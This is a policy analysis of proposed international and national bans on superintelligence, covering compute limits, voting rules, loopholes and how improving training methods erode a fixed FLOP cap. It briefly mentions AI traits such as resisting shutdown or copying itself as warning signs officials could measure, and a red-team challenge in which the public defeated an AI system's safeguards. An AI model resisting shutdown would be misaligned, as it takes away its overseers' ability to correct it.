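If a developer reports a run as required and the treaty's agency, the International Superintelligence Agency, doesn't respond within 30 days, the run is approved automatically. The agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice, and states can appeal if they think the delay is excessive. This works as long as the agency has enough staff. If it can examine 200 reports a month and receives 1,000, it can either send 800 extension notices and deal with the appeals, or let some of the runs start unexamined. Members who wanted a weaker ban could get one by cutting the agency's budget, which would attract less attention than a vote on the limit.

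The damage would be limited, since a run approved because the agency didn't respond still can't exceed 10^24 FLOP. But the agency would also rely on examining the code to notice forbidden training methods, and missing them would add to drift.

### Which changes need the most votes

The agency's Executive Council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold a seat, without a veto, and other countries fill the remaining ten for two-year terms. Ten members make a quorum, and most decisions need only a majority of those present and voting. If only ten members attended, six countries could therefore change the compute limit for the whole world, or fewer if some abstained.

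Scher and colleagues replaced this council with one that initially has two members, the United States and China.

| Change | Website version | Scher and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP start | No reply from the agency for 30 days | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Changing a limit for 30 days in an emergency | The agency's Director-General alone | The technical body's Director-General alone |
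| Changing a limit or technical definition for good | A majority of the Council (8 of 15, or 6 at a bare quorum) | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Exempting an activity from the limit | Two-thirds of the Council (10 of 15) | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
| Amending the main text | Every state, or no objection within 90 days if the Council recommends it | The United States and China |

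The website version makes it harder to grant one exemption than to raise the limit for everyone. If some countries want to train a medical model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, they need ten of 15 votes for an exemption, and the agency would then oversee the run. With only eight or nine votes, they can't get the exemption, but they can raise the general limit to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Every other developer may then train models of that size for any purpose. These voting rules reward people who present an exemption as a technical adjustment.

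Under Article XIV, the Council can change "specific definitions and implementation methods" by majority, but "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose need an amendment. This gives states a reason to present a fundamental revision as a change of definition. Raising a threshold from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24 FLOP hardly looks fundamental, and neither would any of the next nine doublings, but together the ten would raise it about a thousandfold. States that objected could ask for a ruling, but Article XI sends disputes to the Council, where the same majority might decide them.

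The one real obstacle to raising the limit is that technical changes have to start with the Director-General, whom the Council can appoint or dismiss only by a two-thirds majority. A bare majority that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade a Director-General who might not have been their choice. But this safeguard depends heavily on one official, who serves a four-year term.

The emergency power could also do lasting damage. The Director-General can change the limits at once if inaction would pose a "security risk", and the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The clause doesn't rule out loosening the limits, though the drafters probably had a sudden tightening in mind. A government could argue that a rival outside the treaty posed a security risk because it was about to overtake the treaty's members. Scaled up, Scher and colleagues' figures imply that a data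 centre with 16,000 H100s could do about 4 × 10^25 FLOP of training in 30 days, or 40 times the usual limit of 10^24. The resulting model would still exist after the limit was restored.

Research controls are looser still. Article VIII restricts several kinds of research, including better training methods and more efficient AI chips. A division of the agency sorts restricted projects into "Banned" and "Controlled", and for controlled projects, governments only have to monitor the work. The division can interpret or modify the boundary in response to requests from researchers and organisations. Lasting modifications seem to need the Council's approval, but interpretations don't. Most of these requests will probably be for looser limits, because few scientists want their own field banned. Member states can also make requests, and they are the most likely source of pressure for tighter ones.

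Neither version restricts work on prompting, because the definition of AI methods excludes techniques that don't alter a trained model's weights. But Scher and colleagues warn in their notes that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better, and they want officials to watch for this.

### The version with two vetoes

Washington and Beijing can each veto a proposal to raise the limit, an exemption or an amendment, so there is nothing to gain from presenting one kind of change as another. Scher and colleagues describe this arrangement as resilient to short-term pressure to relax the rules.

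Their version is also stricter in that silence no longer counts as approval for a training run, and developers of monitored models can use only techniques on an approved list. A new method is forbidden until officials add it, so the people who want to use it have to make the case for it. Under a list of banned methods, anything new would be legal until somebody noticed it and banned it.

But a veto protects the existing limit, which becomes less effective as methods improve. If the United States wanted to lower the limit in response and China refused, it would stay where it was. The Director-General could lower it in an emergency, but only for 30 days. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, would also have the only votes. If both came to want a higher limit, perhaps because their economic growth had slowed, the other members could object at a review conference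 but could not block the change.

The text is also unclear about what happens if nobody votes. According to the authors' commentary, weakening a provision requires consensus between the two countries. But under Article XIV, the technical body can change definitions subject to a veto, which suggests that a change stands unless somebody objects. A distracted government could then let a change through without deciding to, much as it could have under the 30-day rule that the authors removed.

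Scher and colleagues loosened the research controls. The website version restricts any improvement to the methods for making advanced models, as well as research into AI beyond machine learning. The later wording restricts an improvement only if it "significantly" increases capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduces the computation needed. Research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. Their examples include medical diagnosis and industrial automation, which seem narrow enough, but also "scientific discovery". A system that reads papers in any field, forms hypotheses and plans experiments is an application to scientific discovery, but it is also fairly close to what the treaty is meant to prevent. An official would have to decide whether the condition about general abilities excludes it.

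Neither version has an open-ended military exemption. Both let inspections vary with a data centre's importance to national security, and Scher and colleagues add that sensitive sites might give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks. They point out that armed forces and intelligence agencies may have big computers unrelated to AI, and may refuse to join a treaty that opens them to foreigners. They also concede that unequal treatment could damage the agreement if members thought it unfair. The ban would still apply in full at these sites, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether anyone was obeying it.

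The treaty leaves much open for good reasons. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the proposal describes its figures as guesses. A precise definition would have its own loopholes. If the treaty covered only machine learning, researchers might develop another kind of AI that escaped it. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at Go in 2016, already fits awkwardly into the sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference that the treaty assumes. Because some progress will happen despite the research ban, officials are also supposed to test legally trained models and then revise the limits. The proposal also raises the concern that overzealous officials might impose pointless restrictions on the public.

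Most of these are reasons to let officials tighten the rules quickly, but not to let them loosen the rules just as quickly. A treaty could let a simple majority lower a limit but require the agreement of nearly all members to raise it, and it would lose little of the intended flexibility. This would make an overzealous decision harder to correct, but a decision to tighten could expire after a year unless members renewed it.

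### A US bill that changed before anyone voted on it

The definition of superintelligence in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S.5493 in the Senate) changed before the bill was introduced. On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar published a summary that defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. When they introduced the bill 20 days later, the definition covered a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Stan, in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), described it as a system that beats human performance in "most" domains or tasks.

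The main definition in the introduced bill is narrower than the September summary's in two ways. It leaves out a model that equals good lawyers, accountants and programmers without surpassing them, and a model that surpasses people in a broad range of tasks but fewer than half of all tasks. The summary's definition covers both and amounts to a ban on general AI, while the bill's is closer to a ban on superintelligence. Both versions also cover any system able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment.

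Changing a few words raised the bill's threshold from human level to above it in less than three weeks, and few people outside the field would notice the difference. The bill wasn't hollowed out, because no ban existed yet. Bills often change before their sponsors introduce them, and this change may even have been an improvement.

If the ban starts only above human level, a developer has an incentive to show that its product merely reaches that level, and the result depends on the humans chosen for comparison. The same model may draft contracts better than an average adult but worse than a partner in a law firm. The summary also covered systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level, which is a useful safeguard. Without a clause of that kind, a company could sell a deliberately weakened model and leave the customer to make the final modifications.

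The bill's sponsors have also described its target in terms of control. In a press release from his office, Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful to control", and in the same statement described today's models as too powerful to be properly controlled. Read literally, his statement implies that the ban would cover existing products.

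Stan reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. The bill's threshold is ten times higher than the limit in MIRI's treaty. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP) would both have exceeded the treaty's limit, but both are below the bill's threshold.

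The pause ends when the department has its staff and rules in place, whether or not a technical problem has been solved. Sanders and Casar want the rules to ensure "safe and secure" development, but the department would write them, and the president would choose who runs it. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by quickly appointing sympathetic officials and approving a short rulebook, while one who liked it could prolong it by leaving a few posts unfilled.

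The September summary lists no exemptions for research, medicine or defence. But it would have the department handle some forbidden systems, since officials would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Someone would have to keep a system running while testing whether these measures applied to it. If that testing were allowed to go on long enough, it could become a research programme.

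### How an overbroad ban attracts exemptions

The bill's six "precursor" traits create a different difficulty, because it is unclear whether having one makes a system illegal. If it does, Schlangen's objection in Reason that current models already have some of them is strong. But Stan describes one trait, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign to watch for. If a trait is only a reason for officials to look more closely, the bill covers much less and officials have much more discretion. A new department that didn't want to begin by shutting down popular products would have an obvious reason to prefer this second reading.

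Suppose 1,000 products on sale have a forbidden trait and ten of them are dangerous. The department can examine 100 products a year, so deciding case by case would take a decade. In the meantime, 990 harmless products would be off the market, including ones used by hospitals, banks and other government departments. The quickest solution is to exempt a whole class, such as "coding assistants", but several of the ten dangerous products are probably coding assistants too. The exemption would also cover every later version, including ones nobody had imagined when officials granted it.

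Officials could instead leave the law as it is and decline to enforce it against ordinary products. That avoids a formal exemption, but companies would learn that they can't predict what the department will do from the wording of the ban. It would also be hard to start enforcing the law later against a product that had been on sale for five years.

The penalties also make courts more likely to read the ban narrowly. People who violate it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". American courts traditionally resolve serious doubts about the meaning of a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A judge deciding whether to imprison a programmer over the meaning of "most domains" will probably read the phrase narrowly. Later defendants can rely on that reading, so a vague ban might keep more of its scope if its penalties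 were mild.

MIRI's draft treaty also defines AI too broadly, but this does less harm because the treaty doesn't ban AI as such. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition might cover spellcheckers, but training a spellchecker takes far less than 10^22 FLOP, so its maker never has to request permission or an exemption.

The British bill, sponsored by the MP Alex Sobel, has a purpose clause that would help protect it, because a court could use the words "effective prevention" to reject a reading under which the ban prevented nothing. An overbroad definition would cause the same trouble as in the United States, because ministers would come under pressure to narrow it if it covered products already in use. But no Parliament can bind a later one, so a government that opposed the ban and had a reliable majority could repeal it openly and quickly, and would have less need to hollow it out.

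### Defining the outcome or the warning signs

MIRI defines superintelligence by what it could do to the world, while the American precursor list defines it by traits that appear earlier.

An outcome definition, which covers any system that could destroy humanity, states what people fear, applies to any technology, and doesn't ban harmless systems such as a good AI tax adviser. It would be hard to weaken by redefinition, because few governments would want to vote to permit a greater risk of human extinction. But it may never apply to anything. A developer can always deny that its system could destroy humanity, and each system that hasn't done so seems to support the denial. The word "could" is also vague. Lawyers might argue over whether it means a one in ten chance or one in a million, and no experiment would settle the question.

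Precursors are easier to observe. While people are still in control, officials can measure whether a model speeds up AI research or resists being shut down. Scher and colleagues similarly want to halt progress before anyone builds general AI that could automate AI research, but their definition of superintelligence doesn't mention that goal. A company that built an automated researcher within the compute limits could point out that nobody thinks the system can destroy humanity. States that objected would then have to rely on the vaguer phrase "materially advance".

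But precursor traits are matters of degree, and useful products have them. Dean Ball's complaint that almost any statutory definition would forbid beneficial AI is strongest here. Each trait also needs a test, and whoever chooses the test can change which systems the ban covers. For example, "greatly accelerates AI research" might mean that a team works 20% faster or ten times faster.

Finke, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), discusses limits on specific abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without help or do a large share of today's mental work. Such limits could in principle be permanent, because they would target the danger directly. But nobody has written a specification that withstands attempts to get round it, and governments may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid.

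A ban that combines an outcome clause, precursors and a compute limit seems to be the least fragile. The outcome clause lets later readers compare practice with the ban's purpose, the precursors can trigger an investigation, and the compute limit gives inspectors something to count. If officials weaken one of the three, the other two make the change easier to see. The MIRI treaty lacks the precursors. The American bill has all three, but it becomes overbroad if a single precursor is enough to make a system illegal.

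### Conditions for lifting a ban

Finke is mainly concerned with planned relaxation, which in his scenario means raising the compute limit. He notes that raising it far enough is the same as ending the agreement, even if nobody repeals it.

He surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found none that specifies what success would end it. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country may leave. MIRI's treaty follows the same pattern, with unlimited duration and a right to withdraw on 12 months' notice. In the paper's discussion, but not in the treaty, Scher and colleagues suggest when the world might lift the ban, for example once alignment researchers have had years of success and experts agree that their methods work. Under the treaty itself, governments would take the same step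 of raising the treaty's numerical limit whether they had solved alignment or merely lost patience.

A written condition would help to tell the two apart, but people would try to game it. Finke grades several conditions by accuracy, meaning how well they track the real risk, and by how easily the members could verify them:

| Condition for relaxing the ban | Accuracy | Verifiability | How it could go wrong |
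|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers spend the last years preparing to race |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Someone who wants to keep the ban causes an incident |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential refuses to join |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Companies work on passing the test instead of reducing the risk |

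The last condition scores best on accuracy, but he gives an example of how misleading a test can be. Researchers paid testers to attack an AI system for a combined 3,000 hours, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its condition, the members would have lifted the ban even though the system's defence could be broken.

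An expert council could use more judgment than a fixed test allows. Finke points out that governments may disagree with the council about the risks and see it as a limit on their sovereignty. That gives them a reason to appoint sympathetic members.

He recommends postponing the choice. A compute limit would apply at once, and a new organisation would spend five years working out the conditions for relaxing it, which the members would then have to approve. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The five years would produce evidence about how safety research fares under a ban, which nobody has today.

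The weakness is that the agreement ends after five years unless it is extended. A government that wants it gone doesn't have to persuade the others to relax it. It can reject every proposed condition and then decline to extend. If the limit stayed in force until the members agreed on conditions, rejecting them all would keep the ban in place, but fewer governments might sign. Finke puts a high value on sovereignty for that reason, since in his scenario little besides reputation holds the great powers to the agreement.

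### How words change without an amendment

On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, an executive order directed US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The order applies the name to all AI and leaves its legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

The order has little direct effect on a ban that defines its terms, since a court would use the definition in the statute. It could more easily change how people read the 2025 statement and other texts that use "superintelligence" loosely. If officials call a spam filter Super Intelligence in their documents, a campaign to prohibit superintelligence sounds like a campaign against spam filters. An official could also claim that the government already regulates superintelligence, and the claim would be correct under the new usage.

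Under Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters must start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. China is a party to the convention. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law.

Under the same article, interpreters must also take into account any later agreement between the members about what the treaty means, and any later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". The best-known example is voting in the UN Security Council. Under the UN Charter, important Council decisions need the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members. On a plain reading, a member that abstains hasn't concurred. But for decades the Council didn't let a permanent member's abstention block a decision, and in 1971 the International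 Court of Justice accepted that practice as the rule.

The meaning of a treaty's terms can also change as the world changes. In 2009 the same court interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica use a river for "commerce". Nicaragua argued that the word meant trade in goods, as it had in the 1850s, but the court decided that it now included carrying tourists. The court reasoned that when governments use a general term in a treaty meant to last indefinitely, they normally expect its meaning to develop. MIRI's treaty has unlimited duration and uses many general terms, such as "medical technology" and "safety evaluations".

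The company that trains its model a little more every week shows how this could affect an AI ban. Suppose that in the treaty's second year, the agency treats each week as a separate run and mentions this in an annual report, and nobody objects. Other companies start doing the same, and their governments approve. If a new government complains in year eight, the others can reply that six years of practice have settled what "run" means.

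The complaining government would still have some good arguments. Interpreters have to consider a treaty's purpose, and a reading that lets developers exceed the post-training limit five times over is hard to reconcile with a ban "by any means". The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in 2018 that practice can normally clarify a treaty, but that states haven't generally accepted it as a way to amend one. It also concluded that silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction. Lawyers can disagree for a long time about how those conclusions apply to a case, and under MIRI's treaty the Executive Council would rule on it, rather than a court.

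A government can protect itself fairly easily, however, by objecting in writing and continuing to object. Under this rule, practice changes a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree, so a single member's objections can deprive the others of the argument. Sanctions or sabotage may be out of proportion to a small step, but a diplomatic note takes almost no effort. The government only needs someone to read the agency's annual reports closely enough to notice that the meaning of "run" has changed.

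## How capable AI becomes under a fixed computing limit

The AI that companies trained legally under a treaty would still improve from year to year, even if the members agreed on what a "run" is, never changed the compute limit and caught every violation. Finke assumes this even for a cap below the amounts of compute that developers commonly use. Scher and colleagues concede that by the time their treaty took effect, a model trained at its limit of 10^24 FLOP would be more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today, "potentially much more". How much more depends on how quickly methods improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely.

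### More ability from the same arithmetic

A FLOP count depends on the size of the model and the amount of training text, regardless of what the model learns. Some algorithmic improvements change only the balance between the two. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of their extra computation on a bigger model. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that it was better to increase the model and the text in equal proportion. Developers who followed the newer advice got a better model for the same FLOP count. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, put the gain at a factor of 3.7 for the large runs of 2023.

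Better data can also make a model more capable without more computing, since training on a token takes the same amount of arithmetic whether it comes from a spam page or a good physics textbook. Developers used to train on nearly raw web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, pay specialists to write examples, and have AI systems generate text to teach particular skills. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data.

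In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability for 3% of the computation, according to Epoch AI. An inspector who counts only the computation used to train the small model misses what went into the larger one. Imitation alone doesn't normally make a model better than the one it copies, though, so the gain is limited. Under a ban, the best models to copy would be those trained before it began or under an exemption. A treaty could also count the computation used to train the copied model, but so much AI-written text is already online that inspectors would struggle to tell which model had learned from which.

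Post-training can add a lot of ability for little computation. Early reasoning models, which were trained to work through problems in steps, did about as well on some science and mathematics tests as if they'd had ten times the training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. MIRI's separate limit on post-training restricts the size of those runs, but developers can still improve how they use them.

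Running a model for longer at inference doesn't add to its training computation count. The model can write out more reasoning before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep an answer that passes a check. Suppose it solves a programming problem on 1% of its attempts, and an automatic test can identify a correct program. With 243 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^243, or about 91%. Repeated attempts help much less when answers are hard to check, as with a business strategy.

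Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut its cost to about a third each year, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. At that rate, a budget that paid for one attempt would pay for about 240 five years later. Some of the saving probably comes from small models catching up with big ones, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the gains in training efficiency.

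### How fast methods improve

The usually quoted estimate is that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates the rate with a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 and would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The Epoch AI study covers only the main training run and ends before reasoning models appeared, so it is now mostly of historical interest.

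Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) starts from the observation that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe gives the value of k. Then b is the part of a model's ability that its compute doesn't explain, and a rise in b from one year to the next measures how much methods have improved. Among models using the best methods at each date, each year's improvement had the same effect as using about nine times as much compute, with estimates ranging from three to 40 times.

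MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. In data from 2023 to 2025, the median line implies that the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. The paper predicts a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from two-fold to 200-fold.

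Trend lines like these can rest on very few models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would be a 5^12-fold improvement, or about 244 million-fold. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and they can tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them equally good at real work. One critic argues that the growth rate in the 2024 study could be too high by as much as a factor of nine, because the study treated all developers as having equally good methods.

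A simple comparison avoids some of these problems. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as GPT-3 in 2020, and it does far better on a broad test of knowledge. That suggests an improvement of two to five times a year, though on only one test. The best current estimate seems to be Epoch AI's, though it is very uncertain. After reviewing all this evidence, Epoch's best guess was tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from two to 50.

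### Whether small runs gain as much

These rates may be inflated because they come from years in which developers were also making their training runs much bigger. Gundlach and colleagues tested this with small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, by removing recent improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient. Multiplied together, the individual gains came to 21.7 times the training efficiency of an older design called the LSTM, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 times. Earlier work had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023.

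Most of the difference seems to depend on the size of the training run. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. So a developer whose runs grew every year kept getting more out of the Transformer, which was invented in 2017, and in the statistics those gains looked like a stream of new inventions.

Under a fixed limit, training runs stop growing, so this kind of gain should stop too. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360 times at the scale of 2023. The switch to Transformers supplied a factor of 352, which leaves a factor of about 9.5 for everything else. Even if all of that came between 2017 and 2023, it is only about 1.5 times a year.

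A drafter shouldn't count on a figure that low. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the results for large runs are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. The total also leaves out post-training and better data. Epoch AI points out that AI improved in the year before its article though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale alone.

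A limit of 10^24 FLOP is also high enough that developers would start the ban with nearly all of the Transformer's advantage, since it is above the level to which the experimental results were extrapolated. They would lose only the further gains from using more compute.

### Five years at 10^24 FLOP

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after five years a run at the limit of 10^24 FLOP could achieve what would take 10^24 × g^5 FLOP with today's methods. To hold ability constant, the members would have to cut the limit to 10^24 / g^5 FLOP.

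| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Work done by 10^24 FLOP after five years | Limit that holds ability constant | Years until that limit reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Research restrictions that work well (assumed) | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 17.6 |
| 1.5 | Algorithms only, with no growth in scale | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 11.4 |
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 6.6 |
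| 3 | The 2024 study | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 10^29 | 10^19 | 2.0 |
| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 3.1 × 10^32 | 3.2 × 10^15 | 1.2 |

A threefold gain loosens the limit by a factor of 243. On Scher and colleagues' figures for the H100, that would be like raising the number of chips a company may train on for a year from 31 to 7,500. A tenfold gain would be like raising it to about three million.

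The last column matters because 16 unmonitored chips can do 10^22 FLOP in a week, so a limit below that level is much harder to enforce. With a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall below that level within about four years. With a tenfold yearly gain, that would happen in two years, and by year five a single H100 could exceed the limit in under three hours.

The bottom rows probably exaggerate, because a rate measured over two or three years of rapidly growing budgets is unlikely to last for five years at constant scale. Epoch AI finds its own estimate hard to believe even for past years. At tenfold a year, methods would have improved about a millionfold between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which aren't so different in design. The constant-ability limits may also be too low. If new methods work less well in small runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, a smaller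 cut would be enough to hold ability constant.

Legal models would probably improve fastest at the start of the ban, because developers could copy the strongest model from before it, and copying a known ability is easier than finding a new one. Suppose that model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train, a thousand times the limit. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, legal models would match it after three years. If it improved threefold a year, they would take a little over six. After that, developers would have no stronger model to distill, and progress would depend on new ideas that work within the limit. But by then companies could legally train models as capable as the ones that had frightened governments into the ban.

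### Whether permitted AI would speed up the research

The table assumes a steady rate. But AI systems already help find better training methods, and most proposals would let people keep using the systems they have.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios between 1.1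 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

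A model's ability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of its training methods. If ability grew twice as fast while compute kept growing at its old pace, efficiency must have grown more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it grew two and a half to three times as fast. If efficiency had previously tripled each year, it would now grow by a factor of 3^2.5 to 3^3, or about 16 to 27, each year.

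Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and AI assistance doesn't supply those. Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, so to speed up progress in methods by a given factor, AI must speed up labour by roughly the square of that factor. After allowing for good ideas getting harder to find, she puts the required labour speed-up at about tenfold, close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff report.

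Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks AI gets too much credit for that acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. After accounting for those extra chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

METR also ran a small experiment on a single task, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People had eight hours to speed up a script that further trains a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This is close to the kind of work that would weaken a compute limit, but a script can run faster either by doing less arithmetic or by keeping the chips busier, and only doing less arithmetic lets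 a developer do more within a FLOP limit.

Permitted AI would probably speed up efficiency research, at least for people with enough chips to use its ideas. If a ban began in 2027, researchers would have these assistants from the first day. If each year's legal models were better researchers than the last, efficiency could improve faster each year. But Epoch AI suspects that developers can't improve their methods very quickly without also scaling up their training runs, which a compute limit would forbid.

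### Testing the research restrictions

MIRI proposes countering drift by restricting research. If restrictions held the yearly gain to a factor of 1.3, the limit would loosen by a factor of 3.7 in five years instead of 243. Whether restrictions could achieve this depends on which research inputs they cut.

Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. Suppose that methods would improve tenfold a year without restrictions, and apply the formula to the exponent, so that half the pace means 10^0.5 a year:

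| Labour | Experiment compute | Yearly gain | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Unrestricted | 10 | 100,000 |
| One-tenth | Unrestricted | 1.9 | 26 |
| One-tenth | One-tenth | 1.26 | 3.2 |
| One-tenth, with AI making each researcher ten times as productive | One-tenth | 2.3 | 59 |

On these assumptions, the members can hold the gain to 1.3 times a year if they remove nine-tenths of both the researchers and their experiments. But an AI assistant as helpful as Cotra estimates would make up for all the lost labour, and the five-year gain would rise from 3.2 times to 59 times. A ban that drove researchers out of the field but left good AI and plenty of chips available would do little. Tadepalli likewise concludes that his results support restricting the computation companies use for research. The formula is crude and ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so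 the true gains might be smaller.

Restricting experiments is also more practical than restricting thought, since inspectors can find chips but can't tell what a mathematician is working on at home. The members would need to cap each laboratory's total computation as well as the size of each run, because a laboratory could do a hundred experiments of nearly 10^22 FLOP each and use almost as much computation as one run at MIRI's upper limit. Even a cap on the total would hinder research less than a similar cap would today, because methods that only have to work at 10^24 FLOP need smaller tests than methods for the largest models.

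Improvements in training data are harder to restrict than improvements in algorithms. A company might pay 500 doctors to write worked diagnoses, then train its next permitted model on them. Few people would call that AI research, and Scher and colleagues want their restrictions to be as narrow as possible. If better data has driven most of the recent gains, as Epoch AI suspects, restrictions on algorithms could leave the largest source of capability growth untouched.

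### A fixed limit or an adjustable one

AI would become somewhat more capable under a fixed computing limit despite any research restrictions, so the members would also have to lower the limit. But once officials can adjust it, companies will lobby them to raise it. Rules that make the limit easy to lower and hard to raise would help against open attempts to raise it, but officials could still lower it too slowly.

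Suppose methods become ten times more efficient each year and an agency reviews the limit every January. Developers argue that efficiency only doubles each year, a rate that is inside Epoch AI's interval and supported by respectable research. The agency agrees and halves the limit each year. After five years the limit has fallen to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the agency can point to five reductions in a row. But methods have become 100,000 times more efficient while the limit has fallen by a factor of 32, so a legal training run can do 3,125 times as much as the treaty first allowed.

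The agency would also have trouble getting better data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. An agency that wanted to lower its limit as algorithms became more efficient would need that information. If it published the figures to justify a lower limit, it might spread the methods behind them.

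The members could write a schedule into the treaty at the start, so that the limit fell to a third of its previous level each year without a vote. Developers would then have to win a vote to stop a reduction, instead of only having to block a vote for one. But nobody knows the right rate. If methods improved tenfold a year, the permitted effective compute would still grow by a factor of (10/3)^5, or about 410, in five years. If they improved by only 1.5 times a year, it would shrink to 1/32 of its original level over the same period, and the makers of harmless tools would have a good case for exemptions. The members could test legal models each year and correct a wrong rate, but lobbyists could then try to influence each correction.

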